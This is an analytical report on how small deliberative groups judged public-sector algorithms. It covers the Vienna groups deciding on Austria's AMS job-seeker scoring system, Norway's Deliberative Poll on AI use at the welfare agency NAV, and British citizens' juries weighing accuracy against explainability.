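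A mini-public judging the AMS algorithm could therefore skip the formula and test its members on the facts their arguments depend on, such as who loses access to longer courses and which kind of error is more common. The organisers should also go through the answers with members before the vote. In the online loan study, taking the test barely affected people's confidence, which fell only when they saw what they had got wrong.

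## Small groups decide on a job-seeker scoring system: the Vienna study

Members of a mini-public have to reach a judgement together, but much of the research on AI explanations studies one person at a time, as Naiseh, Webb and colleagues note in *XAI for group-AI interaction* (2024). *Better Together?* is an exception. Schmude and colleagues asked eight small groups and twelve people working alone whether the employment service should introduce the AMS algorithm. Seven of the groups said no, but the individual ballots show considerably more support, and one group of job-seekers rejected the system even though most of its members privately favoured it.

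### A newspaper article, 36 sheets and two ballots

None of the 43 participants had technical knowledge of machine learning. Thirty-one were in groups of three to five. Four groups were mostly people from job counselling, training and social work, two consisted of job-seekers, and two represented the general public.

Each session began with a mock newspaper article. Participants read that a program would soon sort all unemployed people into three groups and that employers welcomed it. In the article, a union representative wanted counsellors to be able to overrule the program, and wanted the group with poor prospects to keep its support. Participants then voted for the first time on whether to introduce the system, and rated their understanding and their confidence from 1 to 5. In the group sessions, they did this on slips that the other members couldn't see.

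The article named age, nationality and education among the factors, but not gender or care duties, so anyone who had missed the Austrian controversy cast their first vote without knowing that the algorithm treats women and men differently.

Participants then received explanations on small sheets of paper, each with one question and a short answer. The 36 sheets covered four categories from Schmude and colleagues' earlier study of lay people's questions: data, system details, usage and context. Each category had three topics, each explained at three levels of detail. For the features, for example, the basic sheet showed plus and minus signs, the second gave the exact weights, and the third described how a statistician calculates them. Participants got the 12 basic sheets automatically and could ask for the other 24.

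After 15 minutes with the sheets, the groups had another 15 to solve four tasks about a fictional job-seeker, together or separately. They then had ten minutes to agree on a yes or no, with conditions if they wished. If they couldn't agree, the researcher asked how they wanted to settle it, for example by majority vote. Group members then cast a second secret ballot. People working alone had 20 minutes for the sheets and 20 for the tasks, then voted again.

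### Harald G. and the four tasks

Harald is 49 and has worked as a waiter all his life. Knee surgery put him out of work for long periods, and he also looked after his mother. He no longer has to look after her, and he is highly motivated and keen to retrain. Participants had to work out whether he can change the data stored about him (yes), which group the system puts him in (low), what support he will get (stabilising measures and closer support, not training) and whether he can appeal (no).

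Three of these tasks only required finding the right sheet, but the one about Harald's group was harder. With the weights Holl and colleagues published, Harald starts from 0.10, loses 0.13 for his age, gains 0.28 for his apprenticeship, loses 0.67 for his knee and loses 0.74 for having worked less than three quarters of the past four years. The sum is −1.16, which corresponds to a 24% chance, one percentage point below the cut-off for the low group. The researchers also accepted an estimate based on the plus and minus signs, but nobody can reliably tell 24% from 26% from the signs alone.

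The sheets also simplified the rule by giving each person one score, whereas the AMS planned to use a separate long-term score to decide who went into the low group. "Low" is therefore the right answer under the simplified rule but may not be under the AMS's actual one.

### Seven groups against, but eleven members in favour

The table recounts the ballots and the tasks from the paper's results for each participant.

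| Group | Members | In favour before | Group's decision | In favour after | Tasks solved (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four retired volunteers | 1 | Yes | 4 | 1.3 |
| B | Two social counsellors, two retirees | 3 | No | 0 | 2.3 |
| C | Two personnel counsellors, a job trainer | 0 | No | 1 | 1.3 |
| D | Three people who had once been job-seekers | 0 | No | 1 | 2.7 |
| E | Two job-seekers, a graphic designer | 0 | No | 1 | 1.3 |
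| F | Five job-seekers | 4 | No | 3 | 1.6 |
| G | Four colleagues at a training and counselling provider | 2 | No | 1 | 2.3 |
| H | Five colleagues, mostly job trainers | 0 | No | 0 | 4.0 |
| Alone | Twelve people | 4 | – | 2 | 3.2 |

In the groups, 10 of 31 members favoured the system before the explanations and 11 did afterwards. The total rose by only one, although 11 members changed sides, because six moved to yes and five to no. Of the twelve people working alone, only two changed sides, both to no.

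These results do not establish that discussion changes more minds than reading does. If it made no difference, twelve people picked at random from these 43 would still include two or fewer switchers about one time in five. Members of a group also influence one another, so the three switches in Group A and the three in Group B are closer to two independent events than to six.

Schmude and colleagues call the decision a clear choice for most participants. That describes the groups' verdicts better than the members' individual votes, which were 20 to 11 against the system in the final ballot. Part of the difference comes from Group F, which decided against the system even though four of its five job-seekers supported it at the start and three still did at the end.

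The researchers don't comment on this. If Group F decided by majority, at least one person who supported the system in the secret ballot had accepted the group's decision against it a few minutes earlier. If it decided by consensus, all three supporters had. Someone may also have changed their mind twice. The researchers quote one of the three supporters as saying, "I don't know what I should say." The two opponents may have prevailed because the others had stopped talking.

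Both groups of job-seekers rejected profiling, but their eight members were evenly split in the final ballot. An agency that recorded only the group verdicts would report that job-seekers oppose profiling.

In the secret ballot, one person in each of Groups C, D and E also switched the other way, to yes, although their group had just said no. Evidently, some people were willing to go against their group's majority when their vote was private.

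### Group B: feature weights become an argument

Group B consisted of four staff and volunteers of a civil society organisation, three of whom initially favoured the scoring system. The oldest, aged 76, was sceptical but thought it would relieve the agency's staff. One of the two social counsellors had supported it for the same reasons until seeing its features. The counsellor found "a lot of ideology" in them, and objected that the system favoured men over women and counted care duties only for women. The 76-year-old called these strong arguments. All three supporters then switched to opposing the system.

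The sheet included a fact that the newspaper article had left out. The counsellor turned this explanation into an argument by connecting the fact to the principle that a public agency shouldn't treat care as women's work. The others could check the fact on the sheet and consider whether they shared the principle. Schmude and colleagues distinguish such arguments, which the speaker can defend against criticism, from opinions, which only express what the speaker believes.

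The counsellor also drew on the case of Harald, whose apprenticeship raised his score although he could no longer work in his trade and the apprenticeship didn't help him retrain. This is a good objection to using an average, because the weight reflects how people with apprenticeships generally fare, and Harald could no longer use his.

However, the argument about gender leaves out that, although the system's scores favour men, a higher score can mean less help. One of the basic sheets stated that people in the high group would mostly get advice, while the middle group kept access to courses. In the published part of the discussion, nobody connected this sheet with the one about the features. The objection in principle still holds, but a member who switched to no to protect women's access to courses may have voted for the opposite outcome.

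Group B also depended heavily on one person, the same counsellor, whom the 76-year-old thanked for working through the calculation. The researchers wonder how the discussion would have gone if the counsellor had argued for the system.

### Group D: whether a fact about a person is neutral

All three members of Group D had looked for work in the past and began as opponents of the system, but they disagreed throughout. A 52-year-old business consultant thought the system could provide a first basis from "unalterable facts", such as a job-seeker having only four years of elementary school, and a human would then add to it. The other consultant, aged 65, denied that such facts were unalterable, because everything depends on how one represents a person. The third member, a retiree, pointed out that someone with little schooling may still be very educated. The younger consultant answered that this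 would be hard to sell to an employer.

That reply is the best defence of the algorithm in any of the published discussions. A model that predicts hiring only has to predict how employers will respond to the certificate, not measure how educated someone is. The retiree's point is still a fair criticism of the agency if it treats the prediction as a judgement of the person, or withholds a course that would have let him show what he can do.

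The group then discussed whether the system's picture of a person was false, as the older consultant believed, or merely incomplete, as the retiree put it. The distinction matters in practice because a counsellor can complete an incomplete picture, as the younger consultant had proposed from the start, but nobody should base a decision on a false one. The retiree and the younger consultant had therefore come close to agreeing on a remedy. They were still divided over whether counsellors would really correct the picture, since the retiree feared that the score would determine the decision in advance, while the younger consultant distrusted the counsellors' own subjectivity.

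The group ran out of time and voted no on the scoring system by majority. In the secret ballot, the younger consultant switched to yes. The older consultant had found the sheets confusing but called the exchange the "centerpiece" of the study.

Schmude and colleagues regard this disagreement as productive because the members examined each other's reasoning and didn't hide their differences. The three drew mainly on their own experience, so their discussion was less closely tied to the explanations than Group B's. Experience may well have been the better source for judging what can be inferred about a person from a school certificate.

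### Group A: agreement for its own sake

The four retired volunteers in Group A started three to one against the system. The only supporter said that even with mistakes, it was better than sitting opposite a counsellor who doesn't like you. A second member thought AI was coming whether people wanted it or not. A third said the matter no longer affected them and agreed "with the majority", though there was no majority yet. When the second member decided in favour, the remaining two followed. One explained that they hadn't changed their mind but wanted "an overall solution", and the other said yes while still leaning towards no.

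The supporter's argument was serious, because officials do treat people unfairly. But under the plan, the disliked counsellor would still allocate the support and could overrule the score. Nobody raised this, although the group had read it in the newspaper article.

The researchers hesitate to apply the obvious label, groupthink, to Group A's decision. In classic accounts of groupthink, members identify strongly with the group, share firm norms and believe that everyone agrees. Group A's members voiced their doubts openly until the last minute and then set them aside. They seem to have done so because they wanted to finish, though they didn't need to, since the rules allowed a majority vote.

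All four also voted yes in the secret ballot, so politeness alone does not explain their agreement. Perhaps they had persuaded themselves, or wanted to be consistent with what they had just said. Members of Group F returned to their own views in the ballot, but Group A shows that a concession made for the sake of harmony can last. A secret second vote will therefore reveal only some of this pressure, and organisers also need the first vote, taken before anyone has spoken.

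The researchers suggest several causes. Group A concentrated on the data sheets and largely ignored those about the features, which had been decisive in Group B. Nobody played the opponent, and the members felt the matter didn't concern them. The last cause can't be the whole explanation, because the members of Group D weren't directly affected either and still argued at length. But they had all once been job-seekers, and Schmude and colleagues had recruited them through their own network, so they may have felt more at ease with the subject and the setting.

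### Why people working alone solved more tasks

People working alone solved 3.2 of the four tasks on average, and group members solved 2.2. This surprised the researchers, because groups often do better than individuals on the same problems. A group can divide the reading, hand the arithmetic to whoever is good at it and catch each other's mistakes.

The groups did all of these things, with mixed results. Dividing the reading saves time, but each member then knows only part of the material. The counsellor who changed Group B's mind thought it made no sense for each member to read a part. Delegating has a similar drawback. The 76-year-old who praised the counsellor's calculation got only one of the four tasks right and afterwards rated their understanding at 2, down from 4.

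A group can correct a mistake only if a member recognises it. In Group G, one member said that "the apprenticeship has 52%", but 52% is the chance for the model's reference person. The same member guessed that Harald was above 25%, and another agreed that he definitely was. A third asked why the rough weights differed from the exact calculation. Answering this would have led the group to the sheet with the exact weights, but the published exchange ends without an answer.

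Group C correctly agreed that Harald could change the data stored about him, but its members reached that answer by discussing whether he could marry, have children or change careers. One member did ask what "change" was supposed to mean, and concluded that Harald didn't have to mention his knee. Schmude and colleagues present this as successful collaboration, which it is socially, but the task was about correcting the agency's records.

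People who worked alone, with nobody to distract them, often read all the sheets in a category in one go, which almost never happened in the groups. Several also calculated Harald's exact chance, which no group managed. The two who asked for the most sheets lost the most confidence in their decisions. One of them changed their decision to no because too much was still unclear, especially how tedious it would be for counsellors to disagree with the system. So people can weigh reasons for and against without a discussion, though many of those who worked alone said they missed hearing other views.

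However, the size of the gap is uncertain. Eleven of the twelve people working alone had a university degree, compared with 15 of the 31 group members. Among graduates, those working alone averaged 3.2 and those in groups 2.9. People working alone also had a third more time for both the sheets and the tasks. On the other hand, Group H raises the average for groups. Its five members found the information together, guessed Harald's group correctly and each solved all four tasks, so their scores are better counted as one good result than as five. Without them, graduates in groups averaged 2.5.

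Group H did match the best individuals. Its members knew and trusted each other, and according to the paper's chart, they asked for more sheets than any other group. The four groups that requested the most sheets also solved the most tasks.

Nine of the 20 group members who voted no in the end had solved three or four tasks, while no one who voted yes had solved more than two. This doesn't show that understanding the system led people to reject it, because eight of those nine, including everyone in Group H, had already voted no before seeing a single sheet.

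Participants' ratings of their own understanding are of little help here. The ratings rose for 12 people, fell for 11 and stayed the same for 20. The researchers suggest that people rate their understanding relative to the information in front of them, and after the sheets they knew how much there was to know. One member of Group D solved every task but lowered their rating from 4 to 3. The job-seeker in Group F who didn't know what to say solved two tasks and raised their rating from 1 to 4.

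### Why the job-seekers struggled

The researchers saw people give up most often in Groups E and F. One job-seeker thought the answer could probably be found on a certain sheet but felt "too stupid for that". Another compared the sheets to letters from a court, in which they understood every word but not the context. Nobody in these two groups stepped in to help, although members of other groups had done so. Once people stopped talking to each other, they also stopped using the sheets. Four of the five participants whose confidence in their decision fell were in these two groups.

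Yet the eight job-seekers in Groups E and F solved 1.5 tasks each on average, slightly more than the retired volunteers in Group A or the counsellors and trainer in Group C. Only one of the eight had a degree, and the difficulty probably has more to do with schooling and dense text than with being unemployed. The only job-seeker who worked alone was a graduate who solved three tasks, so the study can't show whether the others would have done better without an audience.

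The arrangement of the sheets added to the problem. The researchers had reserved the third level for the most detailed and difficult information, and they included there the sheets on whether people can correct their data and whether they can appeal. These are among the first things a job-seeker needs to know, and someone who already feels lost is unlikely to go through a list of 36 questions and ask for these sheets. Some participants told the researchers that the most important information was at this level.

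Schmude and colleagues propose developing the explanations with job-seekers, using simpler language and balancing text with pictures. A digital version could offer summaries and suggest which sheet to read next. To build trust, they suggest first giving members a small problem to solve together, such as the Wason card selection task, or assigning roles, including an opponent.

The assigned opponent might well have helped Group A. The Wason task is riskier for Groups E and F. Most people get this logic puzzle wrong on their own, and although groups tend to do better, someone who already feels stupid may not want to start with it. Everyday help might do more, such as a moderator who reads the sheets aloud and asks the quiet members first. The study didn't test any of these measures.

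### Who chose the material, and what was at stake

Schmude and colleagues recruited participants through organisations they knew, public calls and personal contacts. Participants received €20 or €30. The researchers say they weren't aiming for results that hold for a whole population, and the share of yes votes is not an estimate of Austrian opinion. Estimating that would require a random sample, such as the one used for Norway's Deliberative Poll.

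Even for these 43 people, the verdict depended on how the researchers presented the system. Schmude and colleagues compiled the sheets largely from work critical of such algorithms, but they tried to be fair. One sheet listed four ways the system could make counsellors' work easier and four ways it could make it harder. Other sheets were less favourable to the AMS. The researchers told participants that the AMS would contact people in the low group at least once a year, but not that it had also planned to offer them much closer contact through an outside organisation. They wrote on another sheet that the system had become an argument for cutting the AMS's resources. The AMS would presumably have wanted to comment on both points.

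Harald is also a sympathetic case, because he is motivated and wants to retrain, but the system steers him away from training. Everyone spent 15 or 20 minutes on him shortly before the final vote. A different example, such as a job-seeker underrated by a biased counsellor but not by the software, might have pushed people the other way. But 29 of the 43 participants voted against the system on the first ballot, before they had heard of Harald, and 30 were against it at the end, so the material may have influenced who changed sides but can't have produced most of the opposition.

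One sheet reported a test on 172,054 cases, in which the model was wrong about a quarter of the time. For every 100 people, it wrongly predicted that about 15 would find work and that about 11 would not. Participants saw these figures only if they asked for them, and they do not appear in any of the published arguments. The groups argued about which features the system should use and whether it could do justice to a person, but they said little about how often it would be wrong or whom its errors would hurt.

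The study also had no group that talked without the sheets, or that read them and voted without talking. The people working alone come closest to the second, but they differed from the groups in schooling and time, so the study cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the discussion. Schmude and colleagues have also shifted their emphasis somewhat. In the preprint's abstract, they wrote that the explanations helped groups create shared understanding and find arguments. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, they added that groups "rely heavily on social dynamics".

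The groups' decisions also had no practical effect. The AMS algorithm had been on hold since 2021, and no official was waiting for the result. One member of Group A gave in partly because the system wouldn't affect them, and might have resisted longer in a binding vote. But real consequences can also make people more cautious about speaking. Group G included two executives, and Group H included a team lead who sat with the job trainers. Disagreeing with a superior isn't very risky in an imaginary referendum, but it might have been riskier if their employer had been about to buy the system.

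## A random sample of citizens debates AI at the welfare agency: the Norwegian Deliberative Poll

Unlike the Vienna study, Norway's 2022 Deliberative Poll started from a random sample, which Norwegian and American researchers drew from the population register. Some of the people sampled debated the use of AI at NAV, the country's welfare agency. Support for its use rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale, and most participants ended the day somewhat in favour.

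### How a Deliberative Poll works

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, introduced the Deliberative Poll in the 1990s to find out what people would think about a question if they could consider it under good conditions.

Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026) describe the traditional format of a Deliberative Poll in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*. About 200 to 300 people, chosen to represent the population, answer a survey and receive balanced briefing material. Over several days, they alternate between small discussion groups and plenary sessions with experts. The moderators don't express opinions, correct false statements or push for agreement. At the end, everyone answers the same survey again.

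The poll collects participants' answers privately and requires no group verdict. Nobody has to give in so that the group can finish, as members of Vienna's Group A did, but the group also never has to agree on conditions that all its members could accept.

### Five hours online

The Norwegian Deliberative Poll took place online and lasted five hours, according to Arnesen in *Enhancing public sector AI*. Of 24,001 people drawn from the register, 207 took part, in two events in June and September 2022. After receiving briefing papers on their topic, 118 of them discussed AI in the public sector, and the other 89, who served as the control group, discussed carbon capture and storage.

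A Stanford platform replaced the human moderator. By default, a participant clicks a button to speak and has 45 seconds before the next person in a visible queue gets a turn. Anyone can interrupt for up to 15 seconds. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, the software prompts the whole room. It also typically prompts anyone who has been silent for three minutes. The screen shows arguments for and against each proposal. Participants vote on when to move to the next item, but the software moves them on if they run too far over time.

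After the first discussion, each group voted on two questions for the experts, and a member of the research team put these to the panel. The participants then repeated these steps with new discussion points.

The small-group part was fairly short. The platform's records show that 224 people were assigned to rooms, more than the 207 whose answers the researchers analysed, and that the second event took place in November. They spent 381 hours in the rooms altogether, or 1.7 hours each, with about ten people in a room at a time. Even with constant discussion, each person could have spoken for only about ten minutes. Still, 1.7 hours was more than the Vienna groups had for their sheets, tasks and decision.

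The software doesn't check facts either. A misreading like the one in Vienna's Group G would go uncorrected unless another participant or an expert noticed it.

The lack of a human moderator may not matter much. Gelauff and colleagues, who helped develop the platform, cite a Finnish trial that randomly assigned people to meet in person with a moderator, by video with a moderator, or on the platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats.

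### Who debated AI and who debated carbon

The comparison is most convincing if participants were randomly assigned to topics. In *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues (2024) call their study a control group experiment, which normally implies random assignment. Their supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), states that participants were randomly assigned to discussion groups, but not to topics. Arnesen writes only that they were "divided into two groups".

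The differences between the people who discussed each topic are consistent with chance. The researchers tested whether 18 measures, including age, county, education, political views and trust, predicted which topic a person discussed. Only self-reported knowledge of AI did so at the usual 5% threshold, with the AI group already reporting slightly more. Chance would produce about one such result in 18 tests.

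The uneven group sizes are a little less reassuring. If a coin toss had assigned each of the 207 people to a topic, a split at least as uneven as 118 to 89 would occur about one time in 20. The organisers may have planned unequal groups, or some people may have stayed away because they received briefing papers on their topic beforehand and it didn't appeal to them. Random assignment to topics is therefore likely but not certain, and it would not rule out this kind of dropout.

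### An invitation, a new home and parole

The AI group debated three uses of AI. The one closest to the Austrian case concerned people on sick leave. NAV staff choose which of them to invite to a dialogue meeting about how they could return to work more easily. A model could help staff choose by predicting how long each person will be away.

If the prediction is wrong, someone may have to attend a pointless meeting, or may miss one that would have helped. Both errors matter to a person who is ill, but a missed meeting is easier to put right than a missed training course. In the version that Schmager and colleagues showed to 20 Norwegians, people could refuse to let NAV use their data for the prediction, without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage. The AMS plan presented to the Vienna participants gave job-seekers no right of appeal.

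The second use was choosing a municipality for refugees with permission to stay. Case managers at the Directorate of Integration and Diversity do this by hand, using information about each refugee. The third was deciding which prisoners to release on parole. Norway had not adopted AI for this, but other countries use models that predict reoffending, and these have been controversial.

None of the three was a finished system in daily use. Arnesen notes that Norwegian authorities were still exploring AI for decisions that directly affect individuals. As in Vienna, participants therefore had no results on which to base their opinions.

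### Measuring the change by hand

Participants rated their support for each use from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as the neutral point. Among those who debated AI, average support for NAV's use rose from 4.315 to 5.174. The debate may not have caused all of this rise, because people might have changed their answers anyway in response to something in the news or because they were answering the survey a second time.

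The method known as difference-in-differences deals with this by subtracting the control group's change from the change in the group of interest:

effect = (AI group after − AI group before) − (control group after − control group before)

For NAV's use, this gives (5.174 − 4.315) − (4.060 − 4.000) = 0.859 − 0.060 = 0.80. The AI group started about 0.3 points more favourable, but this doesn't affect the result because the method compares only changes.

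The table repeats the calculation for all three uses, working from unrounded averages.

| Decision | AI group, before and after | Control group, before and after | Effect by hand | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom NAV invites to a meeting | 4.32 → 5.17 | 4.00 → 4.06 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Where refugees settle | 4.28 → 5.22 | 4.19 → 4.26 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Who gets parole | 3.58 → 4.49 | 3.49 → 3.42 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

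The last column comes from the researchers' regression model. Its figures differ slightly from the hand calculation because the model seems to exclude people who skipped any of the three questions. The model uses 383 answers for each decision, although 394 are available for NAV's decision.

The supplement's labels for these figures appear to be swapped, with 1.00 under refugees and 0.94 under parole. In this kind of model, the constant is the control group's average before the event. The column labelled "refugee" has a constant of 3.53, close to the control group's average of 3.49 for parole. The column labelled "parole" has a constant of 4.24, close to the control group's 4.19 for refugees. Either way, both effects are about one point, so the conclusion is the same.

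With only 207 people, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for NAV's use runs from about 0.3 to 1.4. It is probably too wide, because the model appears to treat each person's two answers as coming from different people. The data are good evidence that support rose, but not that it rose more for one use than another.

The method also assumes that, without the AI debate, both groups' answers would have changed by the same amount. This could be wrong if people who already know something about AI are easier to persuade, because the AI group knew slightly more at the start. But the control group's answers changed little, so it is hard to see what besides the debate could have raised the AI group's by almost a point over the same period.

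A point on this scale is the distance between "neither oppose nor support" and "support somewhat". Average support for NAV's use ended just above "support somewhat". Support for the parole use was about 0.7 points lower than for the other two, both before and after the debate. The AI group's answers on all three uses were less spread out afterwards.

The final survey came at the end of the event, so these results don't show whether the change lasted. They also predate ChatGPT, which has since given many people their own experience of AI.

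### Did knowledge raise support?

Arnesen and colleagues report that participants became more supportive after learning more about the uses. They present this as experimental evidence for the link between knowledge and support found in earlier surveys. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the event as a whole raised both reported knowledge and support.

The researchers asked people to rate their knowledge of each topic from 1 (very good) to 5 (none). For AI, the AI group's average improved from 3.61 to 3.22, while the control group's barely changed. Relative to the control group, reported knowledge improved by about 0.4 points for AI and 0.5 points for both refugee settlement and NAV's choice of whom to invite. After the debate, the average rating was still worse than "somewhat good" for all three topics.

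These ratings may reflect real learning, but the contact-tracing study showed that ratings can rise without it. It would have been more informative to give participants a short test, with questions such as what NAV's model would predict and who would make the final decision.

Even if participants did learn a lot, that may not be why they became more supportive. They read briefing papers, talked to strangers, saw arguments on a screen and listened to experts, and any of these could have affected their views apart from what they learned. An expert may have seemed trustworthy, or participants may have been relieved to find that other people shared their worries. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* attributes considerable influence to moderated discussion among people with different views, but its evidence comes from in-person meetings. To separate the causes, researchers would need additional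 groups that only read the papers, or that read them and heard the experts but had no discussion.

The similar size of the three effects is also a reason for caution. If support depended mainly on facts about each use, one might expect facts about parole and facts about sick-leave meetings to have different effects. The rise of about one point for all three uses could mean that participants had become more comfortable with AI in general, a feeling closely tied to support in the survey by Pickering and colleagues. But the estimates are too imprecise to rule out real differences between the uses.

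A related study suggests that the format itself does not make people favour whatever technology they discuss. *Deliberative polling increases non-expert confidence in assessments about carbon dioxide removal technologies* (Tvinnereim, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) also reports on online discussions among randomly drawn Norwegians. The study is probably the carbon half of the same project, since three of its researchers also wrote the interim report that the Stanford platform lists for the project. Participants became more favourable to one of five ways of removing carbon dioxide, by 0.29 points on a four-point scale, and their ratings of the other four did not change significantly.

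So people can feel more confident in their judgement of a technology without liking it more. This makes it more likely that something in the arguments or the experts' answers persuaded participants in the AI debate. It is also evidence against a general rule that people become more supportive of a technology as they learn about it.

### Who accepts an invitation

Drawing names by lot gave everyone on the register the same chance of an invitation, but fewer than one in 100 of those drawn took part. Because the researchers had register data on everyone, they could compare those who took part with those who didn't, a comparison most surveys don't allow.

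| | Everyone drawn | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 50% | 52% |
| Born outside Norway | 19% | 16% |
| Aged 71 or over | 16% | 9% |
| Voted in 2021 | 69% | 81% |
| Higher education | 37% | 61% |

The participants were fairly similar to the population in gender, country of birth and income. The largest difference was in education. About 14 in 1,000 people with higher education took part, but only between five and six in 1,000 without it did.

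The researchers reweighted the sample to match the population by age, gender and county, and the effects hardly changed. But they didn't weight by education, where the sample differed most from the population, so this check doesn't address that difference.

To see how much education could matter, suppose the debate had no effect on people without higher education, so that graduates accounted for the entire rise of 0.85. In a sample with 37% graduates instead of 61%, the average rise would then be 0.85 × 37/61, or about 0.5 points. Even in this extreme case, support would have risen, provided that the graduates who came were like those who didn't. Arnesen, Tai and Serban, in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, describe it as unclear how such shifts vary between demographic groups, so people with less schooling may or may not react differently.

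Education can also affect what a mini-public talks about. *Does Democratic Innovation Reduce Bias?* examined eleven Dutch citizens' meetings and found that their output largely reflected the preferences of more educated people. Crime and immigration, which worry many residents, rarely came up. The Norwegian organisers chose the topics themselves and counted every private answer equally, which removes part of this problem, but they could not make up for missing arguments from people who were not there.

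In a follow-up summarised by fAIrgov, Arnesen and Skiple studied recruitment to this Deliberative Poll and one held in 2021. They consider the participants fairly representative, especially since the organisers used no quotas. Young people and immigrants, who often don't vote, were well represented. Their assessment is fair on age and origin but generous on education.

Arnesen and Skiple also ran a conjoint experiment on what would make people accept an invitation to take part. People were more willing to come if the payment was higher, if participants were chosen by lot instead of anyone being able to sign up, and if they didn't have to reveal their opinions in public. Not having to speak publicly may matter especially to job-seekers and claimants, because they would be discussing an agency they depend on. In Vienna, some job-seekers fell silent even though nothing was at stake.

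Register data can't show why people refuse. Jacquet (2017), in *Explaining non-participation in deliberative mini-publics*, points out that differences in education and political activity don't explain individual refusals, and interviewed people who had turned down an invitation to one of three Belgian mini-publics to learn why. The Norwegian register also doesn't record people's trust in the state. If people who distrust NAV are less likely to spend five hours discussing its plans, the sample would look representative and still lean towards approval.

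### Why Norway and Vienna reached different answers

Seven of the eight Viennese groups rejected the AMS algorithm. But the Norwegian groups never voted on a verdict, so comparing individual answers is fairer.

| | Norway, NAV's use | Vienna, AMS algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| People | 118, drawn by lot | 43, recruited through organisations, public calls and contacts |
| With higher education | 64% | 60% |
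| What the system helps decide | Whom to invite to a meeting | How much and what kind of support a job-seeker gets |
| Question | Should NAV be open to using AI for this? | Should the employment service introduce this system? |
| Before | Average of 4.3 out of 7 | 14 of 43 in favour |
| After | Average of 5.2 out of 7 | 13 of 43 in favour |

The Norwegians started slightly above neutral, while two-thirds of the Viennese started out opposed. The events then raised support in Norway but left total support almost unchanged in Vienna. The difference in starting views may not have the same explanation as the difference in effects.

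The consequences of each decision probably explain part of the initial difference in support. Being invited to a meeting matters less than being placed in a group that gets less training. The Norwegian answers on parole fit this explanation, since support was lowest where a mistake could keep someone in prison or release someone dangerous. Yet support for AI in parole decisions also rose by about a point and ended above neutral, so high stakes alone don't stop people from becoming more favourable.

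The Viennese also had much more to object to, because they could read the formula's individual weights, including the ones that turned Group B against the system. It is easier to support "artificial intelligence" for choosing whom to invite than to support a formula that subtracts points for being a woman. This, and the sheets' reliance on critical research, could be part of the reason the explanations didn't increase support in Vienna, but they don't explain why most participants were opposed from the start.

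Trust in the state is another plausible reason for the more favourable start in Norway. Schmager and colleagues interviewed 20 people, and 19 agreed to let the AI tool use their data. One explained, "I don't have time to read all this, but I trust the government." Seeing the prototype made about eight people more comfortable with AI in public services and four less so. The 26 randomly selected people at Teknologirådet's *Citizen workshop* were broadly positive too.

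Austrians may trust their employment service less, and some of the Viennese may have remembered the public argument about the AMS algorithm. But nobody asked both groups the same questions about trust, so we can only guess how much it matters. Such trust also doesn't clearly strengthen the Norwegian result, because someone who approves without reading the information is judging the government more than the system.

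The participants also differed, though the two samples were surprisingly similar in education. Many of the Viennese worked in job counselling or were looking for work, while the Norwegians were a cross-section of those willing to come. Professional experience may have made the counsellors more critical, but it probably doesn't explain everything, since the eight members of the two job-seeker groups split evenly in their final vote.

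The wording of the question may matter as much as any of these. The Norwegians rated how far they supported NAV being "open to using" AI, and could choose "support somewhat". The Viennese had to vote yes or no on introducing a particular system. People could support NAV's interest in AI and, without contradicting themselves, reject the first model it proposed once they saw its weights. A yes or no vote also forces people with mixed feelings to pick a side, and many of them may prefer to leave things as they are.

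Researchers could test which explanation matters most by showing a random sample of Norwegians the AMS sheets and asking for a yes or no, or by having Austrians rate the idea of AI-assisted meeting invitations. Until someone does this, NAV can cite the Deliberative Poll as evidence of cautious openness to using AI to choose whom to invite to meetings, but not as approval of a specific model, and still less of a system that decides who gets training.

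A Deliberative Poll can also ask about the rules for such systems. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, as part of Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The topics discussed included consumers' rights and the legal duties of those who develop or use the systems. Similar questions in Norway could show what people who "support somewhat" would want NAV to guarantee first.

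## Citizens' juries, workshops and online voting on AI in public services

Participants in the Norwegian Deliberative Poll rated how much they supported AI at NAV but were not asked to write conditions for its use. Writing such conditions is the main task of a citizens' jury, a mini-public, often of 12 to 30 people, that questions experts and writes recommendations. Workshops are less structured, and online platforms let thousands of people vote on one another's statements.

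### Two British experiments, 2018 and 2019

The RSA, a British charity, used funding from the AI company DeepMind to bring together 25 to 29 people from England and Wales on four days between May and October 2018. The participants had to decide when, if ever, automated decision systems are appropriate. According to the RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology*, they questioned 24 expert witnesses and discussed cases from recruitment, healthcare and criminal justice.

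The case closest to welfare was HART, software that helps police in Durham decide which arrested people to offer a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. Like the AMS, the police wanted to concentrate help on a middle group, here people at moderate risk of reoffending. Some jurors doubted that 62% accuracy was good enough, and some worried that postcodes would bias the results. Many said they would be unhappy with a counterfactual explanation, because people can do little or nothing about their postcode or criminal record.

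The jury's conditions included unbiased training data, independent audits, an explanation of each decision, a right of appeal, and staff trained well enough to challenge the software. They did not include a minimum accuracy, so a police force could accept every condition and still not know whether 62% accuracy is acceptable.

In February 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked two citizens' juries whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes them less accurate. The juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, each had 18 members and met for five days. One expert argued for accuracy and another for explanations. The jurors then considered four scenarios and chose between three imaginary systems in each. *Project explAIn* (ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, 2019) describes the procedure, and *Trading off accuracy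 and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the votes.

| Scenario | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

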